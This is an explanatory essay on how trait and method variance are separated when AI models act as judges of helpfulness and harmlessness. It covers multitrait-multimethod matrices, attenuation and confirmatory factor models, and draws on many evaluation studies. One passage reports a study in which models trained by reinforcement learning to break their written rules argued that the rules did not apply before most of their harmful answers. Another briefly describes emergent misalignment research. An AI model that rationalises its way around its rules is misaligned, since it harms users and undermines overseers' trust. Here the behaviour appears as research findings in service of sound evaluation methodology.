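# Separating trait from method variance when AI judges grade alignment

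## Scores from AI judges, and what trait and method variance mean

Developers of AI assistants have to compare thousands of answers from one version of a model with thousands from the next. People are too slow and expensive to grade them all, so other AI models do much of the grading. An evaluator gives a large language model a user's request, the answer being tested and instructions, and the model returns a score or a preference. The model that grades is the judge, and the model whose answers it grades is the system.

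The score is supposed to reflect some quality of the answers, usually how helpful or how harmless they are. Psychologists call the quality being rated the trait, and the way of scoring it (which judge, which instructions, which scale) the method. When scores differ from one system to another, some of the difference comes from the trait (trait variance), some comes from consistent effects of the method (method variance), and the rest is chance. The same high helpfulness score may come from a helpful system or from a judge that rewards long answers with bullet points.

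### Where the numbers come from

Judges work in two main formats, which *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of biases in AI judges, writes as functions. In scoring, y = LLM(I, Q, R), where the judge takes instructions I, a question Q and one response R, and returns a number y. In pairwise comparison, y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂), where the judge takes two responses instead of one and y is its choice between them.

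When judges compare answers, their choices must be converted into scores. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five judges 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous systems. Each judge wrote a brief justification and then a verdict of A, B or tie. Han and Kim ran every comparison twice with the order swapped, and counted a win only when the same system won both times. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each system a strength s so that system i beats system j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ), and ranked nine systems by strength.

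Scoring methods also vary. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had a judge check each short science answer against ten yes-or-no items and used the number of yeses as the score.

A reward model also produces a number, but it learns to do so from people's choices between answers and needs no instructions when it scores. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers two responses at each step of a conversation and recorded which one they picked. In the usual formulation, the model gives each answer a number r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only differences between the numbers are meaningful, so the zero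 point is arbitrary. Bai and colleagues then used the numbers as rewards to train an assistant to write answers that score high.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Most work on these two traits goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which defined an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts the scheme among the most prominent and influential of its kind. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, as concisely and efficiently as it can, asks for details it needs and redirects ill-informed requests. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory content, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive advice. Askell and colleagues called all the criteria at least somewhat subjective, and added that what people consider harmful varies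 with culture and context.

In practice the definitions are often less detailed than that. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" as they saw fit. They also used a different task to collect data on each trait. For helpfulness, workers made ordinary requests and picked the better response; for harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the worse one. Preference models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so what they had learned about one trait led them to prefer the wrong response on the other. Training on a mixture removed most of the problem. Researchers still dispute whether the traits inherently conflict, and *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) cites work on both sides. Either way, the two words are meant to name different qualities, so if a grader's helpfulness and harmlessness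 scores always rise and fall together, something other than the two traits is probably moving them.

### Reliable is not the same as valid

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, applied the standard terms of educational testing to AI graders. Random error varies from one occasion to the next and averages out to zero, while systematic error persists. In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a "true" score T and random error E (X = T + E), and reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. An evaluator can estimate reliability by scoring the same answers twice and correlating the two sets of scores.

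AI judges have random error. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten scores per answer from the same judges at a moderate temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) and found that at least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. This error is easy to reduce by running the judge several times and taking the mean.

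Validity is the degree to which scores reflect the trait they are supposed to reflect, and repeating the grading does not improve it. The "true" score, T, in the reliability formula is only whatever stays the same across repetitions. A judge that adds half a point for every bulleted list will do so every time, so the half-point becomes part of T and raises the reliability.

Among the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had test–retest reliability above 0.95 but heavily favoured one position in a comparison, deviating from an even split by 0.19 and 0.125 respectively. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picked the answer in position A would earn a perfect test–retest score.

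Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found the same gap between consistency and accuracy in essay marking. Nine of twelve judges reached the conventional 0.80 threshold for consistency with a single call, and the other three needed two. But on three of four sets of English essays, the best judge came no closer to a trained human's scores than a second trained human did.

Researchers have named the most common habits of human raters, and the two that matter most for AI judges are severity and halo. Severity is a rater's consistent tendency to score low (the opposite tendency is called leniency). Halo is the influence of a rater's overall impression on ratings of separate qualities.

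AI judges differ widely in severity. When Sunkavalli's twelve judges marked the same 977 Brazilian essays, they spread over 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, yet their correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlations can be similar despite this spread because subtracting 100 points from every essay doesn't change a correlation. Severity also differs in harm ratings. *StereoTales* (2026) compared models' ratings of harmful stereotypes with people's. Google's Gemini and Gemma models rated harm lower than people did on nearly every attribute, in places by about a full point, while several OpenAI models were close to the human level or slightly above it. If one judge grades every system, uniform severity shifts all the scores equally and doesn't affect the comparison. It distorts results when different judges grade different systems, or when a fixed threshold decides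 what passes.

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed halo in ratings of teachers. Ratings of their intelligence and voice quality correlated 0.63, which seemed absurdly high. The evidence of halo in AI judges is milder than the term suggests. Sunkavalli measured halo in AI judges and two trained human raters on the same essays. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone rater, although this result depended on how the comparison was set up. Asking for each quality in a separate call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16.

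### What can count as a method

"Method" covers more than the name of the judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, treat the judge as a pipeline, and a change at any point in it can move a score while the answers stay fixed. These are the parts that matter most often:

- The judge model. Across the four datasets that Yang and colleagues used, no model was the most accurate everywhere.
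- The wording of the instructions. Among the harmfulness judges in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), one prompt tells the judge to treat irrelevant answers as refusals and score them zero. Leave that line out and a rambling non-answer to a dangerous request could land anywhere on the scale.
- The scale. A ten-item checklist, a mark out of five and a mark out of 1,000 leave different room for differences. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, single-answer scores bunched near the top and produced frequent ties.
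- Scoring one answer or comparing two. A lone answer gives the judge no anchor; a pair brings in order effects.
- People or AI, and which people. Crowdworkers, trained raters and visitors to a voting site are separate methods as well.

The code that reads the verdicts is also part of the method. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, judges debated before deciding, and the software recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for A.

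Whether variance in scores counts as trait or method depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. Campbell and Fiske (1959) made this point about questionnaires in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, noting that a tendency to agree with any statement is a nuisance to one tester but what another wants to study. The same is true of politeness in refusals. It is part of harmlessness under Askell and colleagues' definition, but under a narrower definition concerned only with dangerous information, a judge that rewards a courteous tone adds method variance.

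An evaluator has to vary the method to detect method variance. Zhu reports a standard reliability coefficient of 0.5223 for a judge's checklist verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts on the same answers, so the coefficient barely changed even though 4.72% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. With one judge and one prompt, the judge's errors are mixed with the differences between answers and between checklist items, and an evaluator cannot separate them using those scores alone.

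### Single answers or whole systems

Scores can be correlated across single answers or across systems, where each system's score is an average over many answers. The choice can change whether a judge looks good or bad. In Han and Kim's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched individual human votes poorly, with a Cohen's κ of 0.27 (κ measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). But when it ranked the nine systems, it ordered only two of the 36 pairs differently from the human ranking (a Kendall's τ, or rank correlation, of 0.89). GPT-6 Luna, using the same prompt, ordered 15 pairs differently (τ = 0.17).

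Averaging explains both results. With about 120 comparisons per pair of systems, random errors largely cancel, including the noise in single human votes. A habit of favouring one system's style remains, because it shifts the scores in the same direction every time. Moving from answers to systems therefore shrinks the share of variance due to error, and the trait and the system-specific part of the method account for the rest. Any claim such as "this score is 40% method" holds only for the unit of analysis it was calculated on, whether answers or systems.

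It also holds only for the set of systems compared. Four judges in *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal work at magistrate level, ranked models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 where 1 is perfect, so judges do not always disagree about systems. But *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding systems of widely varying quality raises such figures even when a judge cannot tell the top contenders apart. In Zhu's simulations, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved the reliability coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68, with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%.

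### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

In 1959, Campbell and Fiske argued that validating a test requires showing both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that different methods agree when they score the same trait. Most psychologists at the time checked only for this, by correlating a test with another test of the same trait. Discriminant validity means that scores for different traits stay distinct, even when the same method produces them. A test can fail by correlating too highly with a test of a different trait.

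They proposed scoring at least two traits by at least two methods each and putting every correlation in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The original names for the table's regions are hard to follow, but Trochim's textbook page, *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, explains them in plain language. The regions differ in whether the two scores being correlated measure the same trait and whether they come from the same method.

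| Region of the matrix | Trait | Method | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagonal | same | same | The score repeats |
| Validity diagonal | same | different | The methods converge on the trait |
| Heterotrait-monomethod triangle | different | same | Related traits, or a shared method |
| Heterotrait-heteromethod triangle | different | different | Related traits, or methods that are not independent |

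Campbell and Fiske then set four criteria.

1. Correlations between different methods for the same trait should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to be worth pursuing. This is the test of convergence.
2. Each of them should exceed the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method.
3. Each should also exceed the correlations between different traits scored by the same method.
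4. The pattern of relations among the traits should be the same in every triangle, whichever methods are involved.

The last three concern discrimination. Trochim adds a rule about the reliabilities, which should be the highest values in the table.

Campbell and Fiske expected failures and found many. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while courtesy as rated by classmates and courtesy as scored by a word-association test correlated only 0.13. They also complained that researchers mostly published incomplete comparisons, with two methods and one trait or several traits and one method. AI evaluation still has this problem. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) gives its judge separate instructions for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, then checks the verdicts against two other AI judges and, for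 harmlessness and honesty, a human annotator. Agreement was strong, especially on harmlessness. This is evidence of convergence, but it doesn't show whether the judge's scores for the three values are distinct from one another.

### A worked matrix

Suppose an evaluator scores many systems on two traits, helpfulness and harmlessness, by three methods: two AI judges from different companies and a panel of people. Standardise every score to mean 0 and variance 1, and let each one be 40% trait, 40% method and 20% random error:

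score = √0.4 · T + √0.4 · M + √0.2 · E

T, M and E are also standardised and are uncorrelated with one another. The two traits correlate at 0.2. Each method contributes the same M to both of its scores, as a pure halo effect would, and the M's of different methods are uncorrelated. Because all the variables have variance 1, the correlation between two scores is the sum of what they share.

- Same trait, same method, scored twice: the trait part and the method part both repeat, and the error does not. 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, the reliability.
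- Same trait, different methods: only the trait part is common, so the correlation is 0.40.
- Different traits, same method: the traits share 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08, and the method adds its full 0.40, which makes 0.48.
- Different traits, different methods: 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08.

| | Helpful 1 | Harmless 1 | Helpful 2 | Harmless 2 | Helpful 3 | Harmless 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful 1 | (0.80) | | | | | |
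| Harmless 1 | 0.48 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Helpful 2 | 0.40 | 0.08 | (0.80) | | | |
| Harmless 2 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 | (0.80) | | |
| Helpful 3 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.08 | (0.80) | |
| Harmless 3 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 | (0.80) |

The scores converge: the correlation between different methods' scores for the same trait is 0.40, well above zero, although with fewer than about 25 systems it would not be statistically significant. It is also higher than the 0.08 for pairs that share neither trait nor method. But it is lower than the 0.48 for different traits scored by the same method, which means judge 1's helpfulness score correlates more strongly with judge 1's harmlessness score than with any other method's measure of helpfulness. Discriminant validity therefore fails, even though every score in the table has a respectable reliability of 0.80. The fourth criterion can't be tested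 here because it compares patterns of correlations among traits, which requires at least three traits, and two give only one correlation.

More repeats would not make these scores pass. If each judge's scores were averaged over enough runs to eliminate random error, each score would be half trait and half method, and reliability would rise to 1.00. The correlation for the same trait across methods would rise to 0.50, but the correlation for different traits within a method would rise to 0.60, making the failure slightly worse. In general, with a trait share t, a method share m and a correlation r between the traits, the scores pass when t(1 − r) is greater than m, regardless of random error. With r = 0.2, the method share has to be less than four-fifths of the trait share.

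The shares can also be recovered from the matrix. Subtracting the correlation for different traits and different methods from the one for different traits and the same method gives a method share of 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40. Campbell and Fiske read their own invented example this way, comparing 0.51 with 0.22. The subtraction depends on the assumptions, above all that the methods are unrelated, which two AI judges with common habits would violate. Statistical models fitted to such matrices exist largely to relax these assumptions.

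Helpfulness and harmlessness may trade off against each other. If the correlation between the traits is −0.5 and everything else stays the same, different traits under one judge correlate −0.20 + 0.40 = +0.20. Anyone relying on that judge would conclude that helpful systems tend to be harmless, when in this example the two traits trade off. The scores would also now pass the third criterion, because 0.40 is greater than 0.20, even though they contain as much method variance as before. The subtraction still gives the right amount of method variance, 0.20 − (−0.20) = 0.40, so it is a safer guide than the third criterion for these two traits.

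Real judges can look worse than the invented ones. Xiao and colleagues built a matrix for summaries written by 17 systems, with expert ratings and two GPT-based judges as the methods and four qualities as the traits. GPT-4's scores for coherence and relevance had reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.96, and correlated 0.90 with each other. Some of that correlation is legitimate, since the experts' ratings of the two qualities correlated 0.69. But GPT-4's coherence score correlated only 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, and 0.75 with both their fluency and their relevance ratings. That fails the second criterion, that a score should correlate most strongly with other measures of the same trait, which Campbell and Fiske worried might seem too obvious to state. With 17 systems, the gap between 0.65 and 0.75 could easily be chance, but the 0.90 correlation is harder to explain that way.

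## The view that agreement with people is enough

Many evaluators would not mind if a judge failed Campbell and Fiske's criteria. They use it in place of human raters, so they want to know whether it gives the verdicts people would have given. Psychologists call this criterion validity, which means that a score predicts an outside measure, the criterion, that the tester cares about. An employer can use an aptitude test that predicts job performance without knowing which abilities the test draws on. For an AI judge, the criterion is human opinion, and on this view the split between trait and method doesn't matter as long as the scores track that opinion.

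Users of a judge's scores often need only a ranking. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to know which is better, and a biased judge can still rank them correctly even if its scores don't measure helpfulness alone.

### The case for the view

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed using strong models such as GPT-4 in place of human evaluation, which they called the gold standard. They compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 expert votes on MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and with votes from Chatbot Arena. On MT-bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between people.

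GPT-4 reached that figure despite its biases. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, it kept its verdict only 65% of the time. When they padded lists with reworded copies of the same items, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. They proposed fixes for some of the biases but stressed that agreement with people was high anyway. On this view, a bias matters only as far as it lowers agreement.

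The best evidence that a judge can rank models correctly while getting many single answers wrong comes from *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen judges, two of them simple text-matching rules, marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One rule checked only whether the answer contained a reference answer. Its agreement with people on single answers was 0.64, compared with 0.96 for individual people against their own majority vote. These figures are Scott's π, which like κ measures agreement beyond chance. Yet the rule ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Mistral 7B, a small model also used as a judge, had a rank correlation of 0.98 and a π of 0.66.

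Trivia questions have right answers, though, and the nine models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so they were easy to tell apart. Closely matched models are harder to judge. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on such pairs and nearly 100% of the time on very unequal ones.

### How evaluators choose a judge now

Agreement with people is still the usual way to choose a judge and defend the choice. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand groups of people, had experts score 100 responses and adopted GPT-5 as judge because its scores correlated best with theirs, at 0.76 against 0.71 for Qwen3-Max and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Pro. With 100 responses, the 95% interval around 0.76 runs from about 0.66 to 0.83, so GPT-5's lead may be partly due to chance.

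*L2-Bench* (2026), which covers language teaching, chose its AI judge by weighing agreement with humans against stability and cost. The chosen judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a κ of 0.719 with human raters, gave the same verdicts on a second run and cost about $0.003 per task. Because the top-ranked system was also a Claude model, the paper compared the judge's verdicts with those of a judge from an unrelated model family and found a κ of 0.764.

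A common standard is that the judge should agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators labelled rule violations in model responses, and the judge's κ with them was 0.71, within 0.05 of the annotators' κ with each other. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a panel of AI judges had agreement scores of 0.71 and 0.81 with two annotators, and the annotators' score with each other was 0.68.

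These figures depend on the mix of cases. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses about whether a description was faithful. The judge had called every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccuracies. The agreement expected by chance for such a judge is also 102 out of 105, which makes κ exactly zero. A correlation can instead understate how good a judge is. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), where judges decided whether two records describe the same thing, correlations with people were 0.86 to 0.92 overall but only 0.23 to 0.41 among true matches. People had scored all of those matches high, and such a narrow spread lowers a rank correlation even if the judge is good.

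### Conclusions that survived a change of judge

If a finding reflects one judge's habits, a different judge should not reproduce it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran this check in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a set of written rules, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking them. Claude models had generated the training data and done most of the grading. The researchers had a model from another family regrade samples of 250 to 300 items for each of four important measures.

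The κ between the old and new judges was 0.88 for both how harmful an answer was and the labels describing the model's reasoning, 0.89 for the kind of explanation it gave, and 0.99 for leaking. The comparisons between models came out the same with either judge. After the same reinforcement learning, the rule-trained models argued that their rules did not apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model, and the judges disagreed on too few answers to reverse that 58-point gap.

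However, the new judge models used the same rubric as the old ones, so this kind of re-judging would not remove an effect of the rubric.

Judges can also agree on aggregate scores while often disagreeing on single comparisons. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) tested activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes. The goal was to make answers about climate emphasize one value, such as social justice, over others. A judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and picked the answer that put more emphasis on a given value. A method's score was its win rate on the intended value minus its average win rate on the other values. The best method scored +15.25% with DeepSeek as the judge and +15.42% with GPT-4o. On the 7,200 single comparisons behind the nine methods' scores, the two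 judges agreed only 59.2% of the time, with a κ of 0.393.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the noise in close calls averages out. It does for their main finding, but the rest of the ranking was much less stable. The rank correlation between DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's scores for all nine methods was only about 0.51, and the method that DeepSeek placed eighth came second under GPT-4o. With 50 questions, some of that is chance, but neither judge alone would have given a user a reliable ordering of all nine. When DeepSeek compared two methods directly on 50 selected items, it favoured the corrected one on 40%, 48% or 66% of them, depending on how the researchers phrased the question.

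Human annotators and the AI judge, DeepSeek, agreed that the researchers' correction improved the method, but they apparently disagreed about which quality had changed. In DeepSeek's judgments, the correction worked mostly by reducing unwanted emphasis. The win rate on the other values fell from 49.4% to 42.9%, while the rate on the intended value barely moved, from 55.2% to 56.8%. Human annotators chose the steered answer more often for the intended value (33% with the correction, 15% without) but no less often for the other values (14% with, 12% without). The human figures count ties against the steered answer, which may explain part of the mismatch. Checking only whether people and the judge ranked the methods in the same order would have missed this disagreement.

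Absolute scores are less robust than comparisons. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. They cite earlier work in which the reported rate changed substantially when researchers re-scored the same outputs with a different judge or threshold. They therefore used two judges from different families, measured each model's change from its starting point with each judge, and averaged the two results.

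*From Atomic to Agentic* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, makes the general argument for trusting comparisons between models, which is that one judge graded them all by one rubric, so any remaining bias is unlikely to change their relative standing. This is true if the judge is equally severe with every model. But the paper concedes in the same passage that the judge may score verbose outputs slightly too high, which would favour the more verbose models.

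### What a correlation with people can show

Random error limits how well a judge can correlate with people. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent,

observed correlation = correlation without error × √(judge's reliability × people's reliability)

The correlation without error cannot exceed 1, so the correlation an evaluator observes cannot exceed the square root. Psychologists use the term "attenuation" for this lowering of correlations by error.

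*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 small open-weight judges on 1,600 news summaries. The reliability of the quality estimates was 0.859 for the people and 0.948 for the judges, so the ceiling on the correlation between them is √(0.859 × 0.948) = 0.90. The observed correlation was 0.37, and dividing by the ceiling raises it only to 0.41. Random error therefore explains very little of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, most of which comes from stable differences between the two panels.

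Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found something similar between two AI judges in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its own alignment scores almost perfectly (an intraclass correlation of 0.98), but its rank correlation with GPT-4.1 mini on 100 completions was only 0.60. Unless GPT-4.1 mini was very inconsistent, the disagreement between the judges is mostly systematic.

A judge can agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still fall below the ceiling. Suppose two people's scores correlate at 0.50, and only because they share an opinion. Each person's scores then measure that opinion with a reliability of 0.50, and a judge with a reliability of 0.95 could correlate with a single person at up to √(0.50 × 0.95) = 0.69. If the judge reaches only 0.50, it looks as good as another person, but its correlation with the shared opinion, corrected for unreliability,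 is 0.50/0.69 = 0.73. Squaring that gives 0.53, so nearly half of the judge's repeatable variance is unrelated to the shared opinion. The comparison can also favor the judge when it is measured against a majority vote. Pan and colleagues report a κ of 0.51 between judge and people and 0.41 among people, but they compared the judge with the annotators' majority vote, which is less noisy than any one annotator.

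Even a correlation at its ceiling would not show why the judge and the people agree. They may both respond to the trait, or share a habit, such as a liking for long and confident answers. Suppose, as in both cases below, that the trait makes up a share t of the variance in both sets of scores, a shared habit makes up a share m, and the two are uncorrelated. The correlation between the judge's scores and the people's scores is then t + m.

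| Share of variance | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Habit common to judge and people | 0 | 0.30 |
| Separate habits of each | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Random error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Reliability** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Correlation between judge and people** | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The judge in case A measures the trait twice as well as the judge in case B, yet their reliabilities, ceilings and correlations with people are identical. More answers or more raters would only make the estimate of 0.60 more precise.

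Scoring a second trait helps somewhat. If helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at 0.2 and the shared habit affects both, the judge's helpfulness scores would correlate with people's harmlessness scores at 0.12 in case A and 0.36 in case B. But case A would also produce 0.36 if the traits themselves correlated at 0.6, so the evaluator needs a further assumption to tell the cases apart.

Someone who holds this view can reply that a habit the judge shares with people is not a fault. If users like long answers, a judge that rewards them correctly predicts what users prefer. This is a good reply when helpfulness just means what people prefer, but it is weaker for harmlessness. A rater without a chemistry degree may not know whether a set of instructions would work, and a confident tone could sway both the rater and the judge. Their agreement would then be poor evidence about the danger. Evaluators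 can also partly predict human labels from surface form.

### Similar scores, different hard cases

The main finding of Cong and colleagues is an objection to relying on overall agreement. Their summaries came from 16 systems, and raters scored each one from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. For people and AI judges separately, they fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each rating from four things:

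log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = summary's quality − rater's severity − dimension's severity − threshold for the step

They then calculated how far each rater's actual rating was from the predicted one, ignoring direction, and averaged these differences over the raters. They call this average "residual hardness". By this measure, a poor summary can still be easy to judge if everyone rates it as the model predicts.

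People and AI judges found different cases hard. Their hardness values correlated at only 0.145 over 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension. Using just the three expert raters and the seven largest judges raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but the rank correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09. The mismatch depended on the dimension. For consistency, which involves checking claims against the article, 75% of cases counted as hard for the AI judges and 51% for people. For coherence, 35% counted as hard for the AI judges and 57% for people. An evaluator who saw only the 0.69 correlation would not know that the judges were least predictable on factual checking.

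The best reply is that attenuation applies to hardness too. Each human value averages only eight deviations on a five-point scale, and Cong and colleagues don't report how reliable these values are. If the reliability were, say, 0.2 for people and 0.4 for the judges, the highest correlation we could expect would be 0.28, and the observed 0.145 would be about half of that. The judges were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and were tested on one dataset with one prompt, so stronger judges may share more of people's difficulties.

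Hardness also doesn't show whether a judge scored a summary too high or too low. This matters because averaging a system's scores cancels errors in opposite directions but leaves a bias when the errors for one kind of system lean the same way. There is a hint of such a bias in the data. Summaries from systems that copy sentences from the article were hard for the AI judges in 52% of cases and for people in 39%, with a small gap the other way for systems that write their own sentences. If the judges consistently overrate or underrate copied text, the systems that copy are in the wrong place in the ranking. Checking this would require the signed errors for each system.

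## The view that scores must be split statistically

A judge and a panel of people may agree because both respond to the trait or because they share a habit, and the correlation between them can be the same either way. Psychometricians in Campbell and Fiske's tradition argue that an evaluator in this position has too little data, because estimating trait variance and method variance requires a crossed design, in which several methods each score several traits.

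The incomplete comparisons that Campbell and Fiske complained about can't separate trait from method variance. With one judge and five traits, a halo effect looks like a real connection between the traits, and five judges who score only helpfulness may all be rewarding general polish.

### The factor model

The standard tool for such data is confirmatory factor analysis, which explains the correlations between scores by unobserved variables, called factors, that the researcher specifies in advance. Schmitt and Stults (1986), in *Methodology Review*, compared it with the alternatives and strongly preferred it. For trait i scored by method j, the model is

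scoreᵢⱼ = λᵢⱼ · Tᵢ + γᵢⱼ · Mⱼ + eᵢⱼ

T is the trait, M is the method's consistent habit, and e is whatever remains. The trait loading λ and the method loading γ measure how strongly T and M affect the score. If all the variables have variance 1 and the traits are uncorrelated with the methods, λ² is the trait's share of the score's variance and γ² is the method's share. The earlier worked matrix was a special case in which both loadings were √0.4 for every score. Here each score has its own loadings, which the researcher estimates from the data.

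The remainder e contains more than random error. If a judge interprets only the harmlessness instructions in an odd way, that quirk affects one trait under one method, so it ends up in e rather than in the trait or method factor.

The model predicts a correlation for every pair of scores:

correlation = λᵢⱼ · λₖₗ · φᵢₖ + γᵢⱼ · γₖₗ · ψⱼₗ

Here φ is the correlation between the two traits and ψ is the correlation between the two methods. Each equals 1 when the two traits or methods are the same. Software searches for the loadings and correlations that best reproduce the observed matrix.

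Schmitt and Stults illustrate the result with a 1971 study that measured three components of attitudes towards churches with four scaling techniques. For one of the scores, the model attributed 50% of the variance to the trait, 3% to the method and 49% to the remainder (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). It predicted a correlation of 0.66 with another technique's score for the same trait, nearly all of it due to the trait, while the observed correlation was 0.58.

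A researcher can also test the matrix as a whole by removing parts of the model and checking how much worse the model fits. If it fits about as well without the trait factors, the methods don't converge. If it fits about as well with the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness fixed at 1, the scores don't distinguish the two. Removing the method factors tests for method variance in the same way.

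### How the versions treat methods

The fullest version is the correlated-methods model, which estimates the correlation ψ between the method factors of every pair of methods. This is useful for AI judges because two of them may both give longer answers higher scores. The model can attribute that shared tendency to ψ instead of counting it as trait variance.

The correlated-uniqueness model has no method factors. It splits each score into a trait part and a leftover, and leftovers from the same judge may correlate. A judge's halo therefore appears as a correlation between its leftovers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Leftovers from different judges must be uncorrelated, so the model counts a habit shared by two judges as part of the traits.

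In the reference-method model, the researcher picks one method as the standard and gives it no method factor. If the standard is a panel of experts, "helpfulness" means helpfulness as the experts rate it, and a judge's method factor contains the consistent part of its scores that the experts' ratings don't predict. This model suits an evaluator who already trusts the experts. It treats any habit in the experts' ratings as part of the trait, including a habit the judge has also learned from people.

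### Counting parameters

A researcher can't estimate more unknowns than there are observed quantities, which here are the variances and covariances of the scores. With p scores there are p(p + 1)/2 of these, so two traits each scored by three methods give six scores and 21 observed quantities. The correlated-methods model has six trait loadings, six method loadings, six error variances, one correlation between the traits and three between the methods. That makes 22 unknowns, which can't all be estimated however large the sample is.

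The correlated-uniqueness model replaces the method loadings and method correlations with one covariance per judge, reducing the total to 16 free parameters. Using three traits leaves more degrees of freedom.

| Model | Parameters, 2 traits × 3 methods (21 observed) | Parameters, 3 traits × 3 methods (45 observed) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated methods | 22 | 33 |
| Reference method | 18 | 28 |
| Correlated uniqueness | 16 | 30 |

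Schmitt and Stults count 42 parameters for the three-by-three case because they also let each trait correlate with each method, which adds nine. In published applications, including these trait-method correlations led to loadings above 1 and error variances near zero, so researchers usually fix the correlations at zero.

Helpfulness and harmlessness alone are therefore too few traits for the fullest model with three methods. A fourth judge would provide enough observed quantities, 36 for 31 parameters, but each judge's habit would still have to be estimated from only two scores, which is a weak basis. Schmitt and Stults give three traits and three methods as the minimum for testing every hypothesis about a matrix. The obvious third trait is honesty, which completes Askell and colleagues' definition of an aligned assistant.

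### Method effects that multiply

All these models add the method's effect to the trait's. In the correlated-methods model, if all the method loadings are equal, sharing a judge raises the correlation between any two traits by the same amount, however closely the traits are related. According to Schmitt and Stults, however, Campbell and O'Connell found in 1967 that sharing a method raised the correlation most between closely related traits and left unrelated traits uncorrelated.

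In 1984 the statistician Michael Browne proposed a model with this property, in which the correlation between two error-free scores is the correlation between the traits multiplied by the correlation between the judges. Suppose two judges' scores for the same trait correlate at 0.6. Traits that correlate at 0.5 under one judge would then correlate at 0.30 across the two judges, a gap of 0.20. Traits that correlate at 0.1 under one judge would correlate at 0.06 across the two, a gap of 0.04.

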